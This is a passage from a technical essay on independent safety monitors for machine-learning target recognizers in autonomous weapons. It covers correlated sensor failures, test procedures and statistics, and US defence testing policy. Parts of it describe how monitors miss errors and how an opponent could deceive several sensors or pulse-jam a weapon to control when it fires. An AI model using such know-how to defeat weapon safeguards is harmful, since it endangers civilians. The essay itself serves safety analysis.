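The weapon has the same structure, because the bus is safe if either the recognizer or the monitor gets it right. If the recognizer makes a false target call in 2% of encounters and there is a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect, the bound is 2 joint failures per 10,000 encounters. An imperfect monitor may well fail on every dusty image that fools the recognizer, but the bound already allows for that. However, the figure is an average of a 99% chance that no false call ever gets through and a 1% chance that all 200 expected in 10,000 encounters do.

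The bound assumes a lot. "Perfect" means free of failures that matter for safety, so someone must have identified those failures correctly. The term covers the whole channel, including its sensors, and the two channels must share almost no mechanisms. Littlewood and Rushby attribute a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, to a poor algorithm for filtering angle-of-attack data. The software had no diverse backup, and they use the case to show that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

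In practice, assessors have to estimate *p*_A and *p*_B, and their doubts about one can affect the other. If the complex channel fails a test, they may wonder whether the shared requirements are wrong. Littlewood and Rushby propose to put all such concerns into a separate term *C*, the probability of a common cause that defeats both channels:

*C* + *P*_A × *P*_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible, cautious value for *C*. If the complex channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and the simple one has, say, a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from common causes. If a recognizer and monitor share a lens, *C* would have to include failures caused by dust on it, and a value as small as 10⁻⁵ would be hard to defend.

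A learned monitor can hardly qualify as possibly perfect. Littlewood and Rushby would support a claim of perfection with a formal specification, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without a single failure. One failure would refute the claim, and they would then replace the whole channel. The York monitor mislabelled 8% of its test images, so its *p*_B is 1 and the bound is *p*_A, the same as with no monitor. Retraining it on those mistakes would give no reason to believe that it makes no others. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, likewise restricts the product to special cases in which one channel is simple enough. A learned monitor may still stop many false calls, but the evidence for that has to come from measuring how often the monitor and the recognizer fail together.

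A map rule might qualify, for the encounters it covers. Suppose that 6,000 of the 10,000 encounters happen inside forbidden areas, and that dust and false calls are equally common everywhere. The recognizer then makes 120 false calls inside those areas and 80 outside. If the rule has a 1% chance of being imperfect, at most 1.2 of the 120 get through on average, but all 80 outside get through because the rule doesn't cover them. That total of up to about 81 is worse than the 64 joint failures with the learned monitor alone. With both, the learned monitor's 68% coverage cuts the 80 to about 26, for a total of at most 27. So it makes sense to use rules wherever the danger can be written as a rule, and a learned monitor for the rest.

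### What fuzes can teach

Weapons engineers already rely on independent safety features in fuzes, the devices that set off a warhead. The American fuze safety standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two, each of which must prevent unintended arming. The signals that release them must come from different physical environments, and at least one feature must sense something that happens after launch begins. In an artillery shell, one feature can respond to the acceleration of firing and another to the shell's spin. Dropping the shell on concrete may jolt it hard, but it won't make it spin. Littlewood and Rushby describe a similar approach in nuclear engineering, where protection channels measure physically different quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow.

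Several of these principles apply to recognition. A monitor can keep the weapon blocked by default and release it only on positive evidence. In the Tornado shootdown, by contrast, a missing reply counted towards the decision to fire. Designers can let any single check stop the attack. They can choose evidence from different physical sources, so that one event is unlikely to imitate all of it.

However, a fuze only has to detect a launch, which is much easier than recognizing a target. A launch produces forces that engineers can specify in advance, measure directly and reproduce in a test rig, but no such list of forces defines a civilian bus. Fuze features also respond only to the weapon's own motion, so a fuze that works perfectly will arm whether the weapon is heading for a tank or a bus. Adding a heat camera or a radar would provide a different kind of physical evidence about the object,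 but the system would still have to interpret it. If engineers train the recognizer and the monitor with the same wrong labels, both may mistake a bus for a target even though their sensors differ.

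## Choosing sensors that fail in different conditions

A second sensor means the monitor no longer depends on the recognizer's lens, but this helps only if the new sensor works in the conditions that mislead the recognizer. If dust obscures a bus, a second camera would have to look through the same dust, even from behind its own window, whereas a radar might get a clear echo.

### What each sensor measures

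A visible-light camera records reflected light and can capture fine detail such as a row of windows. A thermal imager records the heat objects radiate, so it works at night and can show a warm engine. Radar sends out radio waves and uses the echo to measure an object's distance, direction and speed. Lidar does something similar with laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points. Cooperative identification, which includes the friend-or-foe systems in the shootdowns, relies on the object to transmit its identity or position instead of measuring the object.

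This table roughly shows how much common conditions degrade each sensor. The actual effect depends on wavelength, range and the density of the dust or fog.

| Condition | Camera | Thermal imager | Radar | Lidar | Cooperative identification | Degrades several at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Severe | Little | Little | Little | Little | No |
| Dust | Severe | Moderate; severe if thick | Little | Severe | Little | Yes: camera, lidar, often thermal |
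| Fog | Severe | Moderate to severe | Little | Severe | Little | Yes: camera, lidar, thermal |
| Heavy rain | Moderate | Moderate | Slight to moderate | Moderate | Little | Yes: all but cooperative |
| Heat | Slight (shimmer) | Severe if vehicle and ground are equally warm | Little | Slight | Little | Mainly thermal |
| Clutter | Moderate | Moderate | Severe near metal and buildings | Moderate | Slight (terrain can block radio) | Yes: all but cooperative |
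| Radio jamming | Little | Little | Severe | Little | Severe | Yes: radar and cooperative |

Radar seems well suited to checking a camera-based recognizer in dusty country, though a good echo doesn't guarantee a correct label. Shaya's radar networks classified only 22.8% of vehicles correctly in new scenes, although the radar itself worked normally. Measuring an object's length is easier than labeling it, and some monitors only need the length.

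Cooperative identification is unaffected by dust but covers only vehicles that carry the equipment. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026) simulates cars that share detections by radio and assumes that half the vehicles on the road take part. In a war zone, civilian buses and enemy trucks would probably both send no signal.

### The selection rule

The engineer should choose the monitor's sensor for its performance where the recognizer errs, not for its average. In the dust example, the recognizer makes 45 false target calls in clear air and 155 in dust per 10,000 encounters. If the two components err independently within each condition, the number of joint failures is

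45 × (miss rate in clear air) + 155 × (miss rate in dust)

The existing monitor averages 5% but fails in dust. The other two monitors in this table are invented alternatives with their own sensors:

| Monitor | Misses in clear air | Misses in dust | Average | Joint failures per 10,000 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same camera image | 1% | 41% | 5% | 64 | 68% |
| Equally good in both | 8% | 8% | 8% | 16 | 92% |
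| Better in dust | 20% | 5% | 18.5% | 17 | 92% |

The 8% monitor has a higher average miss rate than the existing one but lets through only a quarter as many false calls. Its miss rate doesn't rise with the recognizer's error rate, so there is no covariance to add, and multiplying the average error rates gives the correct result of 2% of 8%, or 16 in 10,000. Even a monitor that missed 32% in both conditions would let through no more false calls than the existing one.

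But someone has to establish the 8% in real dust, including the thick dust that misled both components in the earlier calculation. The engineer also has to know what the recognizer gets wrong. If its main weakness is misjudging a bus in army paint on a clear day, good performance in dust matters less than measuring something that paint hardly changes, such as length.

Two sensors of the same type can satisfy the rule if they are mounted in different places. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a test vehicle in Munich whose roof-mounted lidar can miss objects close to the vehicle. Its monitor uses a second lidar mounted low at the front, runs on its own computer, and can brake the vehicle. The low lidar covers the roof lidar's blind spot, though fog could still affect both because they work on the same principle.

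### Measured dependence between sensors

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how often camera and lidar fail on the same object. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same driving scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. A detection counted if it overlapped the true position well enough. Their results give the following miss rates, with the last column showing the product of the two individual rates:

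| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

The camera and lidar both missed the same object about one and a half times as often as they would if their misses were independent, a correlation of 0.40. When the lidar missed an object, the camera missed it too 78% of the time. Distance explains part of this, because both detectors do worse far away, but their misses also coincide within every distance band. Distant pedestrians who returned few laser points were a typical case, and both detectors missed 82% of them. Both also missed 26.4% of trucks, compared with the 14.8% expected if their misses were independent.

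The sensors did complement each other for some types of object. The camera was the only sensor to find 16.8% of traffic cones, which are small and return few laser points, compared with 2.9% of trucks. When Cao and colleagues tried weaker camera detectors, the totals changed, but pedestrians were still more likely than cars to be detected only by the camera. An engineer could choose a monitor's sensor the same way, by running a separate recognizer on each candidate sensor and recording which objects each one identifies correctly.

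The figures themselves don't carry over to a weapon. The study counted missed objects, but a weapon's dangerous error is mislabelling an object it has found. Some of the camera's misses may also be objects it detected but placed at the wrong distance. And the study didn't analyse weather, so we can't tell from it whether the dependence grows in fog or dust.

There is less public evidence on radar. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW assessed its first car that lets the driver look away from the road. It warns that radar and lidar software can both struggle to separate a stationary object from its background. That warning would apply to a parked bus, but the paper doesn't report how often the problem occurs.

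An experiment with handwritten characters gives a cleaner but much more artificial comparison. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* reports an error correlation of 0.71 between two networks that read the same images and shared their training data. Separate training data lowered it to 0.58. To imitate different sensors, the experiment then used five networks that each saw the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation fell to about 0.24.

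All five networks were wrong together on about 3% of the digits, compared with about 0.1% expected if their errors were independent. The Wuppertal researchers caution that the result doesn't apply directly to camera, lidar and radar, which differ from one another more than five views of a digit do.

### Multiplying the failure rates of separate channels

Some companies argue that if a car has separate sensor channels, its overall failure rate can be calculated by multiplying the failure rates of the channels. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two development fleets, one that drives on cameras alone and one that drives on radar and lidar alone. The finished car would carry both systems. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same time.

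Weast's *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) states that if each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, both fail together once in 100 million hours. Nobody could drive long enough to test the combined rate directly, but a fleet of 100 cars could establish the rate for each channel in a few months. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* likewise claims that each channel needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, instead of the hundreds of millions needed for a system that combines its sensors early.

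There are good reasons to separate sensors into channels that can each do the whole job. Weast points out that a system designed to use all its sensors at once may not cope when mud covers the camera. A separate channel that works without the camera can continue, and engineers can test each channel on its own.

The multiplication is much weaker. Multiplying hours by hours doesn't give hours, so the calculation has to mean the chance that both channels fail within the same hour. The same arithmetic in minutes gives 6 billion hours between joint failures. The true figure depends on how long failures last, and mud can stay on a lens for hours. The weapon example avoids this problem by counting encounters.

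Dependence is the bigger problem. For two channels with the same small failure rate *p*, the earlier formula with the error correlation *ρ* simplifies to

*J* ≈ *ρp* + *p*²

With one failure per 10,000 hours in each channel, this gives:

| Correlation | Hours between joint failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million |
| 0.01 | 1 million |
| 0.25 | 40,000 |

Weast's target of 10 million hours would require a correlation below about 0.0009. The bottom row uses a correlation close to the one for the five views of a digit. At that correlation, adding the second channel makes the system only four times as reliable as one channel, though a real pair of sensors could do better or worse.

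The Wuppertal researchers show that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the pair directly. Suppose a weapon's designers want at most one joint failure in 10,000 encounters and plan to achieve this by combining two components that each fail in 1% of encounters. They would have to show that the correlation between the failures is no more than about 0.01. At 95% confidence, this takes roughly 38,000 encounters, even if the true correlation is zero. They could instead test the pair directly, which would take 30,000 encounters without a joint failure.

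*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from Mobileye, makes a more careful version of the argument. It doesn't require full independence, only that

*J* ≤ *c* × *p*₁ × *p*₂

for some modest factor *c*. In the dust example *c* is 6.4, and in Cao and colleagues' data it is about 1.5. The second value looks reassuring, but it could not have exceeded 1.9 because the detectors missed so many objects. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, *c* can be as high as 10,000. A small *c* measured on frequent errors is therefore weak evidence about rare ones.

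The paper concedes that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both camera and lidar, but argues that they cause different errors. The camera misses real objects, while the lidar reports objects that aren't there because particles in the air reflect its pulses, so the two sensors would seldom make the same error. This is plausible for fog, though Cao and colleagues' data show that camera and lidar often miss the same objects for other reasons. Weapon designers could use the difference between the sensors' errors by making the monitor block whenever its lidar returns are full of noise. The bus would then be safe in dust, but the monitor would produce many false inhibitions.

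BMW's framework first multiplies the sensors' miss rates, then corrects the result. In its illustrative example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian, and the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively in 1,000 test encounters. Assuming the sensors fail independently, the framework estimates that the system fails about once in 90,000 encounters. According to the framework, a direct test would need about a hundred times as much data to support this estimate.

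But suppose a shared cause blinds two of the sensors once in 10,000 encounters. It has a 90% chance of never appearing in the 1,000 tests, yet it would make the system fail ten times as often as estimated. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* therefore calls for modeling shared causes explicitly and estimating failure rates separately for each one. It also calls for keeping a factor in the model if it affects several sensors, even when its effect on each is weak.

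### How dependence returns

Combining the sensors before the check, known as early fusion, can leave the monitor unable to catch the remaining errors. Suppose a radar can correct all but 16 of the camera recognizer's 200 false target calls. If designers feed the radar data into the recognizer and it learns to use them perfectly, it makes only those 16 false calls. A monitor that checks the same radar data will then miss all 16, because they are the cases the radar could not correct. Applying the monitor's original 8% miss rate (16 of 200) to them would wrongly predict about one joint failure. The Patriot battery's friend-or-foe check had the same flaw.

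Fusion also makes the overlap hard to measure. As Cao and colleagues point out, how much the network relies on each sensor at a given location depends on learned weights, which nobody can look up before deployment. Designers who want an independent radar check should keep radar data out of the recognizer.

Sensors can also share errors in a less obvious way through cueing, in which one sensor directs another to a position. If the camera sends the radar a position that is a few metres off, the radar may measure a real truck parked beside the bus and confirm the attack. The Munich test vehicle's monitor has its own lidar and computer but receives the planned path from the main system. If that path were wrong, the monitor would presumably check the wrong strip of road. A radar that searches the whole scene and reports every object it finds avoids this problem, but it needs more time and computing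 power.

Training can also link the errors of radar and camera models. Because people find radar images hard to read, developers may label them by copying the labels from camera images taken at the same moment. This also copies the annotators' mistakes, which is another reason to label from records of the vehicles actually present.

Shared mountings, clocks and navigation data can cause errors in two otherwise different sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of faults in cameras, lidar and radar, includes vibration that shifts the sensors relative to each other. Timing errors can also misalign their data. If a weapon flies at 50 metres per second and its radar data lag the camera by a fifth of a second, the two sets of data are 10 metres apart, which is enough for the weapon to match the bus with its neighbour. Position reports sent by radio also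 include the sender's navigation error. In the simulation of connected cars, the receiver uses the sender's satellite position to place every object in a message, so one bad position shifts them all.

Some objects look alike to every sensor. A civilian truck has the same outline, engine heat and radar echo as a military truck of the same model. The weapon may attack this protected object even if every sensor measures it correctly, because only its owner and use make it civilian. Adding sensors doesn't help here. The monitor needs information about the place or the traffic, or a rule that keeps the weapon away.

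Estimates of how often sensors will fail together are less reliable against deliberate deception if they are based on random faults or on weather, such as the frequency of dust storms. An opponent who knows which sensors a weapon carries can try to mislead more than one of them, and can choose the time and place. Designers can assume that any single sensor may be deceived and make the monitor block an attack when the sensors disagree, but the opponent can then easily stop legitimate attacks by deceiving one sensor.

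### What a second sensor costs

The most direct drawback is more false inhibition. In Cao and colleagues' data, a system that acted only on objects detected by both camera and lidar would lose 19% of the camera's correct detections overall and 6% of its correct truck detections. The loss would probably be larger if the monitor also required a match on the type of vehicle.

Two sensors can't settle a disagreement by majority vote. Bloomfield and colleagues had this problem with their self-driving golf cart, which measured distance with a stereo camera and a lidar. They could add a third channel or trust one of the two more, and they chose to trust the lidar. A weapon can be designed to hold fire whenever its sensors disagree, but then one unreliable sensor can make it nearly useless. The cart sometimes judged an object at a safe distance to be too close, and a single false alarm brought it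 to a complete stop. The team proposed reacting only after several alarms in a row. A weapon that did the same would ignore some correct alarms from its monitor.

Weight, power and price matter most on small munitions and drones. A camera is light and cheap, while a radar or lidar needs its own transmitter and processing, and a radar's signals can reveal the weapon's position. The added money and weight might be better used for something else, such as a better camera or enough fuel to turn away and look again.

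Training data may be the hardest part to obtain. Photographs of vehicles are plentiful, but radar and thermal images of the particular buses and trucks in an area are not. Measuring how often the sensors fail together requires simultaneous recordings of the same vehicles by both sensors, in dust, fog and rain as well as clear air. Cao and colleagues had about 400,000 labelled objects from three public driving datasets, but too few examples of rare objects and conditions to derive rules for them. They left radar and thermal images to future work.

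## Testing the monitor independently

The error rates in the dust example are invented. For a real weapon, somebody has to measure them, and the developers are badly placed to do it because they will mostly test the conditions they had in mind when they built the monitor. Hodge and colleagues say that independent testers must verify a learned model before deployment. The test images must also be independent of the training sets for both the recognizer and the monitor, or the test will leave out the same conditions those sets do.

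### The test procedure

The target comes first so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the results.

1. Fix the hazard and the acceptable joint failure rate. Suppose the hazard is an attack on a civilian bus and the limit is one joint failure in 1,000 encounters. If the recognizer makes a false target call in 2% of encounters, the monitor has to stop at least 95% of those calls, since 2% × 5% = 0.1%.
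2. Have a separate team collect the recordings, at sites and in seasons that neither training set covers, and with different units of the same sensors. The team should also record which vehicle was where and label the images from that record.
3. Add conditions and object types that are absent from both training sets, such as smoke, or a bus in army paint. To find out what is absent, the testers have to compare the two sets.
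4. Run the recognizer and the monitor on the same encounters, with the thresholds the weapon will use. Lowering the recognizer's threshold would yield more false target calls to test on, but the extra ones would have low scores, and a monitor may find those easier to catch than the confident ones.
5. Score the monitor on the recognizer's errors, by counting how many false target calls it stopped. Count separately how many correct calls it blocked.
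6. Report each condition on its own, with the number of errors behind each figure.
7. Inject sensor faults and repeat steps 4 to 6.

### Safety gained, hazard remaining, availability lost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for the scoring. Let *S* be a score for how safely an encounter ends and *M* a score for how well the system does its job. Averaged over all encounters,

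safety gain = *S*(with monitor) − *S*(without monitor)

residual hazard = *S*(perfect recognizer) − *S*(with monitor)

availability cost = *M*(without monitor) − *M*(with monitor)

In the simplest version, *S* is 0 if a wrong output gets through and 1 otherwise. The safety gain is then the share of encounters in which the monitor stops an error, and the residual hazard is the share in which an error gets past it. In the dust example, these are 1.36% and 0.64% of encounters with protected objects, which add up to the recognizer's error rate of 2%. The residual hazard is the joint failure rate, and coverage is 1.36 / 2, or 68%. The availability cost has to be measured on encounters with real targets, because only those contain correct engagements that the monitor could block.

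The choice of score can change the verdict on a monitor. Guerin and colleagues simulated 53 drives in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while smoke, sun flare, noise or another disturbance spoiled the camera image. A monitor stopped the car when the image lost contrast or when detections jumped about implausibly. The team scored it in two ways:

| Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
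|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Image by image, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors with little downside. Over whole drives, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%, because one false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the drive. The equivalent test for a weapon would score complete attack runs. A monitor that blocks an attack on the bus in 19 frames out of 20 still fails if the weapon can commit to the attack on the twentieth.

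Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor for drones making emergency landings. Rejecting a good landing site can be dangerous, since the drone may not find another. Wrongly inhibiting a weapon that defends a ship can also be dangerous, so testers should count some false inhibitions as a loss of safety.

The measures can also weight some errors more heavily than others. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) used them to score a driving monitor because accuracy treats every misperception as equally hazardous. For the weapon, mistaking a bus for a military truck matters far more than mistaking a tank for one.

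### Why common benchmarks mislead

Many published scores for monitors don't measure how well the monitor catches the recognizer's mistakes. In a typical out-of-distribution benchmark, researchers train a network on one collection of images, mix in images from elsewhere, and measure how well a detector separates the two. As Guerin and colleagues point out, this assumes that the network is always right on familiar images and never usable on unfamiliar ones. The score doesn't depend on the network's answers, so a monitor would get the same score whether the recognizer was excellent or useless.

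Guerin and colleagues' experiment with small photographs shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. They altered the brightness of some test images and tried two monitors, one that used the classifier's internal features and one that used features from a separate network. When the results are recalculated as shares of the classifier's wrong and right answers, the first monitor rejected 23% of each, which is no better than rejecting images at random. The second rejected 57% of the wrong answers and 45% of the right ones.

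Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, found much the same with a detector of people in everyday photographs. They tested whether three out-of-distribution methods could pick out the photographs where the detector had missed someone. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the methods scored between 52.5 and 54.3. The photographs were not unusual, so the methods had little to detect.

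A monitor that the team trained on the detector's mistakes scored 92.9, though the comparison favours it because the other methods were not trained on labelled mistakes. Its score fell to 80.3 on kinds of image missing from its training, such as sketches, cartoons and bad weather. In ordinary photographs, the detector missed 36% of people without a monitor and 16% in the images the monitor accepted. In rain, snow and fog, those figures were 34% and 29%. So a monitor trained on errors can be very good at catching familiar kinds of error but add little in bad weather, where a weapon would need it.

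The paper's summary shows why step 6 needs separate figures. Its conclusion reports that the detector finds 85% of people in accepted images, for both familiar and new kinds of image, but its results give an average of 34% for the new kinds.

Testers can check whether a monitor copes with unfamiliar degradation by withholding whole kinds of it from the developers. For example, the developers might train on haze and blur while the testers reserve dust, ice and smoke for the test. Testers also need to vary the severity, because a test that uses only the heaviest setting can miss failures at lighter ones. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the monitor that measured image properties caught 96% of the runway detector's errors in heavy fog, 76% in medium fog and only 37% in light fog. The detector made slightly more errors as the fog thickened, but far more errors got past the monitor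 in light fog.

Comparing published scores doesn't help much in choosing a monitor either. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, compare methods by the best result reported in each method's own paper, without rerunning them. They also note that the field has no settled best practice for detecting distribution shifts in complex real-world data. Guerin and colleagues go further, saying that a result holds only for the model and operating conditions tested. A monitor with an excellent record on someone else's recognizer therefore still has to go through the whole procedure.

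### How many errors the test needs

Suppose the monitor stops every false target call in the test. If its true coverage were only 95%, the chance of stopping *n* in a row would be

0.95ⁿ

A monitor with 95% coverage would catch all *n* independent recognizer errors with probability 0.95^*n*, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. If a monitor catches all 59 errors in a test, the result therefore supports a claim of at least 95% coverage with 95% confidence.

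The recognizer has to produce those errors, and a good recognizer produces them slowly. At an error rate of 2%, 59 errors take about 2,950 encounters. In dust, where the rate is 15.5%, they take about 380. The table also shows what happens if the monitor misses some:

| Misses | Errors needed for the same claim | Encounters at 2% | Encounters in dust (15.5%) | Encounters in clear air (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
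| 0 | 59 | 2,950 | 380 | 11,800 |
| 1 | 93 | 4,650 | 600 | 18,600 |
| 2 | 124 | 6,200 | 800 | 24,800 |

A single miss among the original 59 errors lowers the coverage that the test supports from 95% to about 92%. The testers have to choose the number of errors in advance, so they can't respond to a miss by extending the test to 93 errors and hoping for no more misses. A team that plans for 59 and extends to 93 only after a miss has a 7.5% chance of approving a monitor whose true coverage is 95%, instead of the 5% it reports.

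Good monitors can also often fail the zero-miss test. A monitor with 99% coverage has a 45% chance of failing by missing at least one of 59 errors. Testing on 93 errors and allowing one miss lowers the chance of failing to 24%. The longer test costs more, but developers who trust their monitor may well prefer it.

Testers can also count joint failures directly. About 3,000 encounters without a joint failure support a rate below 1 in 1,000, the limit from step 1. That is close to the 2,950 in the table, so measuring coverage doesn't save any testing, but it does show which component to improve. The direct count has the advantage of not assuming that the recognizer's error rate is exactly 2%.

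All these numbers depend on the encounters being separate events. Sixty video frames of one bus are closer to one encounter than to sixty, because whatever fools the monitor in the first frame will probably fool it in the next. Dario and colleagues found pictures of the same runway so similar that they kept each runway's pictures together when they divided the data. For the weapon, one pass over one vehicle should count once, and fifty passes over the same bus on the same afternoon should count as fewer than fifty.

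### What a pooled result can hide

A claim of 95% coverage applies to the mix of conditions in the test. If dust makes up a tenth of the 2,950 encounters, the recognizer will make about 46 errors in dust and 13 in clear air. If the monitor catches all 59, the test supports a claim of 95% coverage overall, but only 94% in dust and 79% in clear air. To claim 95% for each condition, the testers need 380 dusty encounters and 11,800 clear ones.

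Failures in rarer conditions can disappear altogether in the overall result. In an invented test with 300 false target calls, ten happen in snow. The monitor stops 288 of the other 290, but only four of the ten in snow. It catches 97% overall, which is enough to support 95% coverage with 95% confidence. If the army then sends the weapon somewhere with a long winter, more than half of the false target calls there could get through.

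Testers can collect a much larger share of their recordings in snow and dust than the weapon would normally encounter, then weight the results by how common each condition is. If they report the results for each condition separately instead of pooling them, anyone who plans to use the weapon in a dustier region can apply new weights.

The required coverage also differs between conditions. In dust, where the recognizer errs in 15.5% of encounters, a monitor with 95% coverage would miss 5% of those errors, or nearly eight joint failures per 1,000 encounters. To meet the limit of one in 1,000, it would need coverage of 99.4%, and the testers would need to see it catch about 460 errors in a row, which would take some 3,000 encounters in dust. If that isn't possible, they may have to conclude that the weapon shouldn't operate in dust.

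### Injecting sensor faults

Recordings from healthy sensors don't show what happens when a lens ices over. Hodge and colleagues list faults such as blurred cameras and a software module that supplies a temperature in the wrong unit. Testers can also freeze frames, delay data, and cut power to the monitor itself.

A test fault has to enter the system before the signal splits between the recognizer and the monitor. If they share a camera, a dirty lens affects the images both receive, so editing only the recognizer's copy doesn't reproduce that fault. Smearing real dust on the camera window is better than simulating it in software, because a simulation relies on its developer's assumptions about what dust looks like.

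Tests should also cover what happens when the fault is removed. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, describes a weapon that loses its data link and satellite navigation and correctly stops short of attacking. Then one clean position update arrives, or a target's track steadies for a few seconds, and the software restores full permission to engage. An opponent who knows this could jam the weapon in pulses to influence when it is allowed to fire. Oktenli wants weapons to withdraw permission at once and restore it only after good evidence has lasted for some time. Testers should therefore plot what the weapon is allowed to do throughout the interference, and look for permission that returns too early or switches on and off repeatedly.

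As dust thins, the monitor may classify the image as normal while the windows of the bus are still blurred. A test that scores the monitor only in the thickest dust and in the clear air afterwards would miss this.

### What testing cannot show

A test can feasibly show that joint failures happen no more than once in 1,000 encounters. Showing that they happen no more than once in a million would take about three million encounters without a joint failure, or 82 years at 100 encounters a day. Yet a weapon used in large numbers could encounter millions of protected objects, as the Patriot batteries did with friendly aircraft.

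*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) makes this argument for flight software at NASA, where the requirement could be as strict as one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Ten copies of such a system running in parallel would average about 114,000 years before the first failure.

Multiplying the failure rates of separate components doesn't solve this problem, and Butler and Finelli show that even a very long test can't justify it. Suppose a system runs three programs and takes the majority answer. Each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail at once every 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. A tester who took this as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 in 10 billion per hour, which is more than 300 times too low. Experiments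 can show that components don't fail independently, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they can't establish independence when failures are this rare.

Fixing each fault and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't make the method workable either. Butler and Finelli estimated that one program, whose failure rate had fallen steadily as its programmers removed bugs, would need 17 bugs removed before it was reliable enough for an aircraft. Finding the last of them would take 42 years, even with tests running a thousand times faster than real operation.

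Simulators can produce millions of encounters cheaply, but more runs won't expose an error that the same simulator put into the recognizer's training images. Testers can check for this by recreating some of their real recordings in the simulator and comparing how often the recognizer and monitor fail together in each version. Simulated images that look realistic to people may still fail this check. I would trust a simulator more for timing, geometry and sensor faults than for the appearance of a bus in dust, though this is my judgement, not a measured result.

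A larger sample doesn't cover conditions that nobody thought to include. Hodge and colleagues add that some known conditions are too expensive or too dangerous to collect data on. Testers can partly address unforeseen conditions by choosing places and times at random. If 300 random encounters contain no condition missing from the testers' list, unlisted conditions probably make up less than 1% of encounters in that area and season. But 1% can matter a great deal when errors concentrate there, and the estimate doesn't apply to a future war.

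### What the tester needs, and what the Pentagon asks for

Independent testers need extensive access to the developers' work, but the developers must not have access to the test images. The testers need the training sets for both the recognizer and the monitor to tell which vehicles and conditions are missing from them. They also need the labelling instructions, the trained models with their thresholds, and a way to feed recordings into both components and log each one's output before the weapon combines them. If the weapon reports only "attack" or "no attack", the testers can't tell whether the monitor stopped a false call or the recognizer never made one.

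The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) supports much of this. It sets rules for operational testing (testing under realistic conditions of use) of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must have access to the training data and technical specifications, and test organizations are to help write contracts that secure the models' trained parameters and the developers' training methods. The manual distinguishes a test set that developers and testers share from an *independent* test set that developers never see. The independent set may not contain any item from the other sets, and it must represent real operations, include examples unlike the training data, and grow over time.

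Two datasets with no images in common can still share sites, and Shaya's radar results showed how much a network can gain from familiar scenes. The manual partly covers this by requiring test plans to describe how the training data relate to the test data, including where each came from, and it suggests measuring how similar the two are. It also calls for checking how faithfully a simulator represents the system and its environment, and for using simulation to explore degraded states safely.

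The manual is less specific about pairs of models. It says that most systems are expected to contain several models and that testing will consider each one and their "combined outcomes", but not how to measure those outcomes. The metrics it names, accuracy, precision and recall, describe one model at a time. It also recommends differential testing, which runs similar programs on the same input and treats any disagreement as a sign of a fault. This can find many bugs, but it misses the case where the recognizer and the monitor both accept the bus as a truck, because they agree. A tester could follow the manual closely and never report a joint failure rate, so whoever commissions the test should ask for one explicitly.

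The manual doesn't apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because its procedures for them aren't mature yet. A separate Department of Defense (2025) guidebook for tests during development recommends adversarial testing and "cognitive instrumentation", which roughly means recording what the software perceives and decides. Those records would make it much easier to score the recognizer and the monitor separately.

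People outside the Pentagon are unlikely to see the results. In July 2026, a government watchdog found that staff cuts at the Pentagon's test office had let weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). The following month, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon was ending its public reports on weapons tests. The Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money, while critics expect costly mistakes.

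## Keeping the evidence valid when the recognizer changes

A joint test measures one version of the recognizer with one version of the monitor. Developers will keep changing the recognizer because new images arrive, the army adds a vehicle to the target list, or somebody finds a mistake. The monitor's old coverage figure may not apply to the new recognizer, even if the monitor is unchanged. Multiplying the new recognizer's error rate by the share of errors the monitor used to miss can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the uncaught error rate, even when the new recognizer is better.

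### Why coverage belongs to the pair

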